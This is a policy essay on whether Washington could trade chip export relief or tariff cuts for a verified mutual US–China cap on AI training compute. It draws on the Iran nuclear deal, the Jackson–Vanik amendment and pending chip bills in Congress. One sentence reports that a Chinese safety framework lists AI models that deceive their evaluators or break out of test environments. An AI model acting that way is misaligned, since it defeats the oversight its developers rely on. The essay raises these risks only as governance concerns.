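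Because one neutral body's report triggered the payment, neither side had to trust the other's account. An AI exchange could work the same way if both governments accepted the inspectors. China could declare its large data centres and put monitors in them, and the first licences would take effect on the day the inspectors confirmed that it had done both.

The deal also had the best-known snapback clause. Normally the Security Council needs a new resolution to impose sanctions, and any permanent member can veto it. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, if a participant reported serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A single veto could therefore restore the sanctions, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

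The clause did not protect Iran from the United States. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was observing the nuclear limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. Washington restored its own sanctions by November. Many European companies left Iran because they feared losing access to the American market, so Iran lost most of the deal's economic benefit even though the other governments stayed in.

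Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then broke them in steps. It exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019 and was enriching to 60% by April 2021. The steps left time for talks on reviving the deal, but the talks failed. By June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

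On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the snapback clause. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the UN sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned a month later. The clause worked legally as its drafters had intended, but it was used far too late to restore the nuclear limits. American sanctions had already done much of the economic damage since 2018, and Russia and China said they did not recognise the return of the UN sanctions.

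The three governments also acted when they did in large part because their right to use the clause was due to expire on 18 October 2025. An expiry date can push a government to use a penalty while negotiations continue. A US–China agreement would do better to let both sides renew the clause whenever they renew the cap.

The text had said that Iran would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. Snapback therefore also gives the country it punishes a way out of the deal. This is tolerable when that country has already broken the deal, but much less so when the complaint is minor or disputed.

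Iran's nuclear limits resemble a cap on AI training in that both set numerical ceilings on a technology with civilian uses. But a breach of Iran's limits was easier to undo, because Iran could ship the uranium to another country, whereas a Chinese laboratory that trained a forbidden model could hand over the parameters and keep a copy.

China could protect itself better than Iran did. If the United States withdrew, China could stop rare-earth exports, whereas Iran had no comparable leverage. China would probably want the agreement to include that right, so that each government could restore its own restrictions after the same finding. It has a particular reason to ask for this, since it took part in the 2015 Iran deal and would be bargaining with the president who left it.

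### Evidence from alliance negotiations

Three bargains are too few to show whether linkage usually helps. The two sides also reached an agreement in all three, so these cases cannot show how often an offer on another subject failed to produce one.

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, addressed this by also studying failed negotiations. He collected data on negotiations for European military alliances that ended without a treaty and combined them with an existing database of signed alliances. He then used matching to compare negotiations that included an offer of trade cooperation with otherwise similar ones that did not.

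Poast found that trade offers made between 1860 and 1945 raised the probability of agreement in alliance negotiations by about 36 percentage points, from 40% to 76%, for example. They also made the resulting alliances more credible. Poast found no positive effect of trade offers on negotiations between 1815 and 1859.

Matching can account only for measured differences. Governments may have offered trade mainly to partners they already expected to sign with, so some of the effect could reflect that expectation. The change around 1860 is also a reason not to treat 36 points as a constant.

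The bigger difficulty is that most of the governments Poast studied were trying to become allies. A country usually gains when trade makes its ally richer, because a richer ally can fight better. Washington would be making concessions to a rival, and chips would strengthen that rival in AI, the field under negotiation. Tariff cuts are closer than chips to what Poast studied. His result is good evidence that adding an economic offer can rescue a security negotiation, but it provides no estimate of the chances for a training cap.

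### When another quarrel ends the restraint

If a training cap is linked to trade, a trade dispute could end it, and Beijing has let an outside dispute interrupt security talks before. In the early 1990s it joined talks on limiting arms sales to the Middle East, but it suspended its participation after President George H. W. Bush decided in 1992 to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, even though the talks did not concern Taiwan.

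Chinese officials later made the connection openly. In 1998, according to Kan, Beijing reportedly asked Washington to promise not to sell missile defences to Taiwan in return for an end to Chinese missile sales to Iran. The two sides did not agree, and in July 2000 Beijing reportedly warned that it would continue spreading missile technology if Taiwan received the defences. The Iran deal had a similar problem in reverse, because several of Trump's objections concerned subjects that its negotiators had deliberately left out.

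A dispute over rare earths could end a limit on AI training, since the two governments already disagree about deliveries. Suppose a single agreement covered mineral licences, rented chips and a training cap. If rare-earth magnets arrived late, Washington might suspend access to the chips, and Beijing might then declare the cap void. Both countries would return to unlimited training, although neither had broken the cap and both might have preferred to keep it.

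The drafters could make this less likely by pairing each commitment with its own penalty. If China delivered too few minerals, Washington could restore some tariffs, but it could cut off the rented chips only for a breach of the cap. Washington would lose some leverage over minerals, but a more durable cap seems worth that loss.

An agreement could also require notice of withdrawal. If either government had to wait 90 days between announcing its withdrawal and exceeding the cap, the other would have time to negotiate or prepare. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that its withdrawal took effect the day after it was announced, because it had already served most of the notice period before suspending an earlier withdrawal in 1993. An AI agreement should therefore say that the full notice period applies again if a government suspends its withdrawal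 and later resumes it.

The two sides could respond to a missed payment by loosening the cap rather than keeping it unchanged or abandoning it. If Washington withheld half of the payment, for instance, the cap for both countries might rise from 10²⁶ operations to 2 × 10²⁶. Beijing would get some compensation, the inspectors would stay, and Washington could reverse the change by paying in full again. But the higher cap would increase the danger from AI, and any models trained under it would still exist after the dispute ended, so the two sides should allow some months to settle the dispute before the cap rises.

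## Getting an exchange approved in Washington

A president can grant most of what Beijing might want from Washington without Congress. He can license chips, suspend a rule and lower many tariffs within days. Limiting American AI labs is harder because no statute clearly lets him cap the size of a training run, so a mutual cap would probably need Congress as well as the White House. In early December 2026, Congress was close to taking away some of the president's power over chips.

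### What a president can do alone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. He exercises it mainly through BIS, and Congress does not vote on licences for AI chips. The Act also exempts export-control decisions from most of the procedures that companies and campaigners use to challenge other regulations in court, so hardly anyone could sue to stop the president from easing a control.

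Under the Act, controls are supposed to protect national security or further American foreign policy. A licence granted in return for a verified limit on Chinese AI training would fit those purposes better than one granted in return for soybean purchases.

The president cannot sell the licence, however. The Act bars the government from charging a fee to consider an application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Washington collects its 25% on the H200 as a tariff. Neither rule stops Washington from asking a foreign government to change its policy in return for licences.

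Rules made this way are easy to undo. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explained that the November rule on rented capacity also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. Biden's officials issued that rule in their last days in office, and Trump's officials announced four months later that they would not enforce it.

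The president can also reduce tariffs that he or a predecessor imposed under powers delegated by Congress. He cannot cut the ordinary rates set by law, because the last general authority to do so for trade agreements expired in 2021. Since the recent tariffs on China are much larger than the ordinary rates, he could still offer large cuts without a vote in Congress.

### Limiting American laboratories

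Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order did not forbid such runs, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A president who ordered a company not to train a model would face a lawsuit and might well lose.

He could instead ask the few companies able to train at that scale to promise not to. Beijing would then have to weigh a cap on its own laboratories against promises that American companies could withdraw, and it would probably ask for a law.

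Congress is not yet considering a cap of this kind in its main AI legislation. The nearest measure is a change to the FRONTIER Act that would make developers disclose automated AI research and submit to audits. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the bill to add these requirements, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Disclosure would not limit the research, but inspectors checking a mutual limit would need the same records.

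### Treaty, law or joint statement

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. The president could instead submit an agreement to both houses as an ordinary bill, which needs a majority in each. Opponents in the Senate, however, can usually force a vote that requires 60. He could also announce a joint statement with Xi, as Biden did in Lima. That would need no vote and would not bind his successor.

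The choice may not be entirely the president's, because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or a law before the United States takes on an obligation to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Government lawyers could argue that a commercial language model is not an armament, but senators might disagree after years of hearing that AI will decide future wars.

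President Nixon took the safer course in 1972 by asking both houses of Congress to approve his interim agreement on missiles. They did, but added a request from Senator Henry Jackson that any later treaty not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. Congress would probably make a similar demand of an AI cap, perhaps that it preserve the American lead.

Congress can also intervene in a deal that the president calls non-binding. In 2015 it passed a law giving itself time to review the Iran nuclear agreement and vote against it. The deal survived because 42 senators blocked a vote on disapproving it. President Obama therefore got his agreement without majority support, and President Trump could leave it three years later without asking Congress.

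### Four bills on chips

Lawmakers were trying to attach chip restrictions to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. The Korea Times reported in November that the Senate version contained three of the four bills below (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

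The fourth, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first. It was dropped from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

| Bill | Main terms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Bans sales to China of the lithography machines that print advanced circuits; restricts equipment and servicing for five Chinese chipmakers; gives allies 150 days to do the same | In the Senate version; final text under negotiation |
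| AI OVERWATCH Act | Lets Congress block chip licences; a revised text permanently bans sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them | In the Senate version; revised text circulating |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking for advanced chips | In the Senate version; final text under negotiation |
| GAIN AI Act | Puts American buyers ahead of Chinese ones | Dropped in 2025; not among the main candidates this year |

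The revision of the AI OVERWATCH Act would make it much harder for Trump to offer Beijing the most advanced chips. The earlier proposal treated chip sales like arms sales, which Congress can vote to block, subject to a presidential veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way, and Trump could still offer chips if he kept a third of either house on his side. The revision would instead impose a permanent ban, so he would need a new law before he could deliver the most advanced chips or even rent them out.

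The MATCH Act would remove different concessions. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* described the April version, which named SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the chipmaker Hua Hong. Licences for their factories would face a presumption of denial, including those for spare parts and technical support. Washington could then no longer promise to let foreign companies keep servicing China's machines, one of its more useful offers, and a president could not easily offer Huawei relief.

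ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* pointed out that no later president could reverse these controls alone. By Schelling's argument, that constraint might help a president get better terms, but he could not deliver the relief on his own even if China offered enough in return.

Only the Chip Security Act would clearly make an exchange easier, because inspectors could use the tracking to check on licensed chips.

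The restrictions looked likely but not certain to pass. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had already backed adding restrictions to the final bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). In the same article, Darrell West of Brookings thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in a bill that funded his defence priorities.

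Trump had not endorsed the bills, but the White House had helped write parts of the AI OVERWATCH Act that cover foreign data centres. That suggests the White House was negotiating the text more than trying to block it. It also had a reason to hurry, because Trump was due to meet Xi in Miami in mid-December and could there promise chips that the final bill would forbid him to deliver.

### A Democratic Congress

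In the elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They take control on 3 January 2027. Even if every Democrat supported an AI agreement, they would need four Republican senators to pass it as an ordinary law over a filibuster, and 11 to ratify it as a treaty. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

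Many Democrats want limits on AI. William Lawrence, a newly elected representative from Michigan, called for a pause in AI development during his campaign, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the party's leaders are among the firmest supporters of chip controls. Jeffries, the likely Speaker, strongly supports the restrictions in the Senate's defence bill, and Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, co-sponsored the MATCH Act.

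The new Congress is therefore more likely than Trump to restrain American laboratories and less likely to let him offer China chips in return. If chips were part of the exchange, Trump would have to accept limits on the laboratories that he dislikes, and Congress would have to accept chip sales that it dislikes. Tariff cuts look easier to get approved, since many Democrats already object to Trump's tariffs and he can remove them without Congress.

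Democrats also distrust the people who would run an exchange. They have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip licences, and some of their incoming chairmen would start by asking who profited from each sale. A president who wanted their support would probably have to show them the terms, including any private understandings with Beijing, before signing.

### The countries that make the machines

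The Netherlands and Japan would have to agree to any large concession on chipmaking equipment. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, earned a third of its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion in China. Its finance chief said in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut its revenue by 14–15%.

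The Dutch government has rejected the MATCH Act. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands would not take dictation from Washington (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The government prefers to decide licences case by case.

Dutch ministers would probably welcome an exchange that let ASML sell or service more equipment, so they should agree to relief more readily than to new limits. Their cooperation would be harder to get if China broke the agreement. Washington would want the Dutch and Japanese controls restored at once, and both governments would have to give up the business a second time because of an American finding they might not agree with. Both should therefore take part in talks on any exchange that involves equipment, and the agreement should specify in advance what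 evidence would oblige them to restore their controls.

Control over servicing would give them considerable power to respond to a breach. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take a long time to hurt either company. IO+ reported that without maintenance, the output of Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, which is still much longer than a 90-day training run.

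### The Treasury, Commerce and State Departments

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads both the trade talks and the AI talks, so he is the official best placed to arrange an exchange. But he wants American laboratories to stay ahead, so he has little reason to slow them down. He might agree to a limit that preserved their lead in return for Chinese minerals or Chinese purchases of American goods.

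The Commerce Department would issue the licences, and the Nvidia affair has badly damaged its standing in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tencent's allowance exceeded the per-buyer limit given in earlier reports.

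Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the H200, according to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. Nvidia then collected suggested changes from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed on their position, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the changes. Negotiators normally hear the other side's objections to a draft, but here Washington had asked for nothing in return.

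Bessent has reportedly led criticism of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's enforcement, though the White House has backed Lutnick. If Commerce decided whether China had complied with an exchange, many in Congress would not believe its finding. The Defense Department or the intelligence agencies would be more credible.

The State Department would negotiate with the allies and clear the text of any formal agreement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio would probably oppose trading chips for limits on AI. He pressed for tighter controls on Huawei when he was a senator, and The Wall Street Journal reported that he was among the advisers who talked Trump out of offering Xi a Blackwell chip in October 2025.

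### Sullivan and Sacks

Two people who disagree about chip sales have both given reasons to reject an exchange. Sullivan's refusal to negotiate over the main controls allows a mutual restraint agreement, but not one that Washington obtains by offering chips.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI, argued for selling China older chips to keep Huawei from capturing the market. He also argues that Washington could not verify Chinese commitments on AI, so he would support chip sales for commercial reasons but not in exchange for such commitments.

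Sacks's objection is stronger against a limit on automated research than against a cap on very large training runs, because large runs are harder to hide. Its strength also depends on what Beijing lets inspectors see. If Washington made its concessions only once monitors were in place, as in the Iran deal, it would be trading them for access it could confirm.

### Nvidia and the AI laboratories

Nvidia wants to sell to China and has lobbied against limits on renting its chips there, but it might still dislike an exchange. Its sales would stop whenever inspectors found a breach, and a cap on training would reduce demand from American laboratories, which are far bigger customers than Chinese ones. The company would gain more from unconditional permission to sell.

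Nvidia's support could now do an exchange more harm than good. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang told senators on 3 December that Nvidia had complied with the law and that he did not believe she was a spy. Beijing has also rejected the spying allegation. But Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, which makes it harder to argue that anyone could control how China uses chips shipped legally.

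The industry's best argument is that export controls are helping Huawei grow. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). If the controls are contributing to that growth, Congress would be locking them in just as they lost their bargaining value. Nvidia's allies in Congress mostly conclude that Washington should allow chip sales without asking for anything in return, not that it should trade the controls early.

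EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that Anthropic still opposes selling China powerful chips or the machines to make them. Anthropic could support offering tariff cuts instead. Selling chips to China may also leave fewer for American laboratories to buy, so even a laboratory that feared AI less than Anthropic does would have a commercial reason to oppose the sales.

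### Voters

AI has become an electoral issue. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

These results help a politician who wants to limit American laboratories, but they are little evidence that voters would support giving China concessions to accept the same limit. A voter who resents a nearby data centre may be worried about electricity bills, and may also oppose sending its chips to China. The exchange would also be easy to attack, because the chip concession is simpler to describe than the inspections its supporters would have to explain. Tariff cuts that lowered prices in American shops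 would be much easier to defend.

### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

Congress has spoiled an exchange with a rival before. In October 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement with the Soviet Union. Moscow would repay part of its wartime debt and, if Congress approved, Soviet goods would enter the United States at the lower tariff rates that applied to most countries' goods.

That August, Moscow had begun charging educated emigrants, many of them Jews, a heavy exit tax. Senator Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment that denied ordinary tariff rates and government-backed credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. Moscow soon stopped collecting the tax, and about 35,000 Jews left in 1973, but Jackson kept pressing for more.

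In October 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger exchanged letters with Jackson describing Soviet assurances on emigration. Jackson then announced that he expected at least 60,000 visas a year. The Soviet foreign minister wrote to Kissinger denying that Moscow had made any such promise.

Congress passed the amendment in December 1974 as part of a trade law, with a waiver that the president could renew each year. Congress also limited new government credit to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years, far less than Moscow wanted for its gas projects. Moscow rejected the trade agreement on those terms in January 1975, and about 13,000 Jews left the Soviet Union that year.

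The amendment did not cause the whole decline, since emigration had already fallen to about 20,000 in 1974. Emigration rose to 51,000 in 1979 with the amendment still in force, and Jackson's supporters could say that Moscow was then trying to earn better terms. But the trade agreement was lost after Congress asked for more while offering less, and Jackson's announcement made a private assurance look like a public surrender.

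Congress could also defeat an AI exchange it disliked without voting it down, by adding terms that Beijing might reject. It might allow 20,000 chips instead of 100,000 and add a condition about Taiwan or Xinjiang. Even if Beijing accepted inspectors in its data centres, it could still refuse to be seen changing its Xinjiang policy at an American senator's demand.

The waiver made the law more flexible with other countries. China received ordinary tariffs under it from 1980, with yearly renewals for two decades until Congress made the rates permanent. In 1993 President Clinton tried to use the renewal as leverage by tying it to human rights. Beijing changed little, American companies wanted the trade, and he dropped the condition a year later. An annual vote on chip licences could also give Washington little leverage if everyone knew it would renew them anyway.

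### Have trade deals made the controls harder to trade?

Washington has repeatedly eased controls, which suggests that a president who wanted restraint could offer chips in exchange. But these decisions may have alarmed Congress so much that no president will get another chance to ease them. The dates help to separate the decisions' effect on Congress from that of the Nvidia scandal, which broke on 29 October 2026.

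Most Republicans stayed quiet when Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025. But lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026, and by July senators had moved to put all three chip bills into the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Opposition had therefore hardened well before the scandal, which seems to have brought party leaders and cautious Republicans such as Scott into the opposition.

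It is less clear that trading the controls caused the opposition. The H200 approval angered Congress more than most of the other decisions, and Washington got no commitment from Beijing in return. Senators might judge a sale differently if China let inspectors into its data centres in exchange, but no president has offered them that choice. Many would object anyway, because they think the chips strengthen China's military whatever Beijing promises about AI training.

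The export controls were negotiable because the president could ease them on his own, and Congress is now trying to change that. If the strict version of the legislation passes, the record since 2025 will be a poor guide to what Washington can offer. Tariff cuts would still be available, and older chips might be too, depending on how the final text defines the most advanced ones.

Congress has taken this kind of power from a president before. After reports that American satellite companies had helped China's rocket programme, Congress classified commercial satellites as munitions in the 1998 defence bill. A former congressman who voted for the measure blames it, in a Townhall article, for encouraging foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. Congress did not let the president relax the classification until 2013, and even then it kept the ban on exports to China.

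But the 1998 law moved satellite licences to the State Department without banning them, so Washington could still offer to process them in its missile bargain with Beijing in November 2000. Supporters of an exchange could ask for similar flexibility in the chip bills. A waiver might let the president license specified quantities of chips or rented computing capacity once he certified that inspectors were working in China and had found no breach, and Congress could vote to end it. Sponsors who see any sale as a danger would resist, but those who mainly object to allowing sales without getting anything in return might accept the waiver, particularly if someone other than the Commerce Department checked the certification.

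## Getting an exchange accepted in Beijing

Even if Congress leaves the president something to offer, Chinese leaders will have to want it more than the freedom to train AI without limits. They will also have to believe that Washington fears AI itself and is not using safety as an excuse to hold China back, that a limit will not keep China permanently in second place, and that Washington will not withdraw its concession once Chinese laboratories have slowed down.

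Nobody outside China's leadership knows how close it is to believing any of this. The evidence consists of official statements, state media, Chinese scholars who rarely depart far from official policy, and outsiders' inferences. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, observed that Beijing had not published an agenda for its official AI dialogue with Washington.

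### The reply to calls for a slowdown

On 14 September 2026, Beijing came closest to stating a position on restraint. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called on AI companies to slow down, and Amodei had also described a Chinese lead as a danger. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development" instead.

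Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* translated Guo's first complaint as one about "threat narratives", which makes it clearer that he objected to the description of China as a threat. He did not say in either version whether China would slow down if the United States did.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China interpreted the reply as a rejection of a coordinated slowdown (Trivium China Podcast, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). State media attacked Amodei's essay. China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", and the newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports Trump's claim that Beijing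 shared his wish to leave AI exactly where it was, but that is only Trump's account of the Chinese position.

Amodei had asked for a slowdown while keeping the chip controls. A Chinese official had good reason to dislike that combination even if he favored slowing down, so the reply is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer that included relief from the controls. No American government has publicly made such an offer.

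Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Chinese technical guidance supports the first claim. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves), models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments, according to technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express (*Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*). A June article in People's Daily Online (2026) supports the second claim. It complained that American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry only weeks after the two leaders had agreed to talk.

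Washington would therefore do better to justify a cap by citing the dangers of any very capable system than by citing those of Chinese AI. But some senators would support a cap only if the president told them it would hold China back, and Chinese officials would read whatever he said to them.

### Why a limit looks like a trap

Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability is one negotiator's impression, but Chinese sources give it some support. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned of containment through safety talks, though it is not a government body and this report takes the warning from Thorbecke's column. Xi has come close to the same point. The Korea Times reported that in July he said the world must keep AI under human control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and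 putting one country's security above that of others.

In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, said Beijing was unreceptive at first to the idea of the first AI talks, partly because it was unhappy about export controls. He said it agreed after realising that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership and that talking had little downside. Because a training cap would have a large downside, Beijing's willingness to talk is weak evidence that it would accept one.

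Inspections would deepen the suspicion. In the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, writes that transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities will be hard to achieve soon, because the two sides lack trust and verification is difficult. Qi Haotian writes in the same collection that neither country is likely to give up a military advantage in AI on its own initiative. Data centres that serve the Chinese armed forces would be the last places Beijing opened to foreigners, and a cap that exempted them would leave China free to develop advanced AI there.

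An inspector who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre would also find smuggled ones, which the Institute for Progress estimates supply more than a fifth of China's AI compute. American prosecutors would want to know where those chips came from, so Beijing would probably want Washington to promise not to use the inspectors' findings to enforce export controls. Congress would probably strongly oppose such a promise.

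Washington could reduce the suspicion with little effort by timing its restrictions better. In early September, Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. In November, the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with third countries. The timing would have weakened the case of any official in Beijing who had argued that American interest in AI safety was sincere.

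### Equal standing and the fear of being frozen in second place

Chinese officials describe the two countries as equals in AI. Guo called them "two leading AI powers" when he confirmed the plan for a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to Lim (*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, 2026), Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set AI standards. Beijing has also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Sun insists that cooperation with Washington is not meant to create a "G2" that governs for everyone else.

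Washington could easily grant China equal rights under a deal. The two sides could write the rules together, accept the same inspections and have the same right to report a breach. But equal rights would not make Chinese models as good as American ones, and Salib and Goldstein argue that China would refuse a deal that left it permanently behind.

A cap on training compute could lock in an American lead, depending on its design. Suppose American laboratories have already trained models with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Chinese laboratories have reached 10²⁶, and the two governments then limit all new runs to 10²⁶. The Americans would keep their better models, and China could not legally match the runs that produced them.

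But training methods would keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a run of 10²⁶ operations could match the old American models after about a year and a half. The same cap would then apply to new models from both countries, so American companies would lose their advantage in the size of training runs. They might still know better methods, and they could run many more copies of their models because they have more chips.

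If limits on research slowed the improvement in methods so much that the computation needed to match the old models fell by only 10% a year, matching them would take about 15 years. A strict agreement on both training and research, the kind most likely to prevent a dangerous system, is therefore also the kind most likely to keep China in second place.

The negotiators could instead set the cap at 5 × 10²⁶. Chinese laboratories could catch up in the size of their runs if they had about 160,000 H200s to spare for 90 days. Chip relief would be worth more to Beijing under this higher cap, since Chinese companies could use the chips to reach it. The United States would be helping China catch up, but only up to the cap. A demand from Congress that the deal preserve the American lead would rule this out, and I think such a demand would also be the surest way to make Beijing refuse.

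Chinese leaders might accept even a frozen gap with the United States if they expected it to widen without a deal. Daniel Remler, who attended the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Some leaders of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch up. If Xi agrees with them, a limit on both countries would stop China's position from getting worse. But Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close the Chinese company Moonshot had come with its Kimi K3 model. A leader who gave that more weight would expect China to gain by continuing to compete. It is unknown which view prevails in the leadership.

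Japan accepted an unequal limit in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which held its battleship fleet to 60% the size of the American or British one. It could not afford an open building race against the United States, and in return the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A rising power may therefore accept second place for a while if the alternative is worse and it receives something for its security, but a cap on AI that Chinese officers and engineers regarded as humiliating might not last.

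The two sides could also disagree over how weak China is. The Los Angeles Times described a pattern of Beijing saying it is behind and winning easier terms, as some in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. American negotiators would suspect the same tactic if China asked for a higher cap or a later starting date. China is short of chips, but it would also have good reason to exaggerate the shortage.

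How much second place matters to Chinese leaders depends on what they want from AI. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He says China treats general AI as infrastructure for the whole economy and does not stake everything on the most advanced model. If so, a high enough cap would fit existing policy. But he also calls AGI a "strategic asset", and the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to discuss it in public. Beijing may therefore dislike an agreement that gives up the chance to be first, even if its strategy does not depend on being first.

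### Self-reliance and American chips

Xi has made self-reliance in science and technology a central aim of economic policy. In chips, this means Chinese companies should be able to design and make what the country needs without relying on foreign suppliers who might cut them off. Buying American chips helps the economy today but works against that aim, because every Nvidia chip a Chinese company buys is an order that Huawei does not get. With fewer orders, Chinese chipmakers earn less and get less practice, so the country depends on foreign suppliers for longer.

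Export controls have strengthened the case for the policy. A June Global Times commentary, "Higher walls, stronger innovation", presents the restrictions as a spur to Chinese technology. After the November rule, Chinese experts said in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* that such measures would not stop China's steady progress in AI. State media would say so in any case, and claiming not to need the chips could also help Beijing bargain for better terms. Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s available to it is better evidence, because it meant doing without chips that Chinese companies wanted.

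Relief is worth even less to Beijing if Washington might withdraw it. In an earlier example, Beijing gained 4 from eased chip controls and lost 1 from a limit on AI. Suppose it gains the 4 only if the relief lasts. If Washington withdraws the relief, Beijing ends up 2 worse off than if it had never accepted it, because its companies have neglected Chinese suppliers in the meantime. With an even chance of withdrawal, the relief is worth 1 on average, which only offsets the loss from the limit, so Beijing gains nothing from the deal. The November rule on rented chips will have raised any Chinese estimate of that chance.

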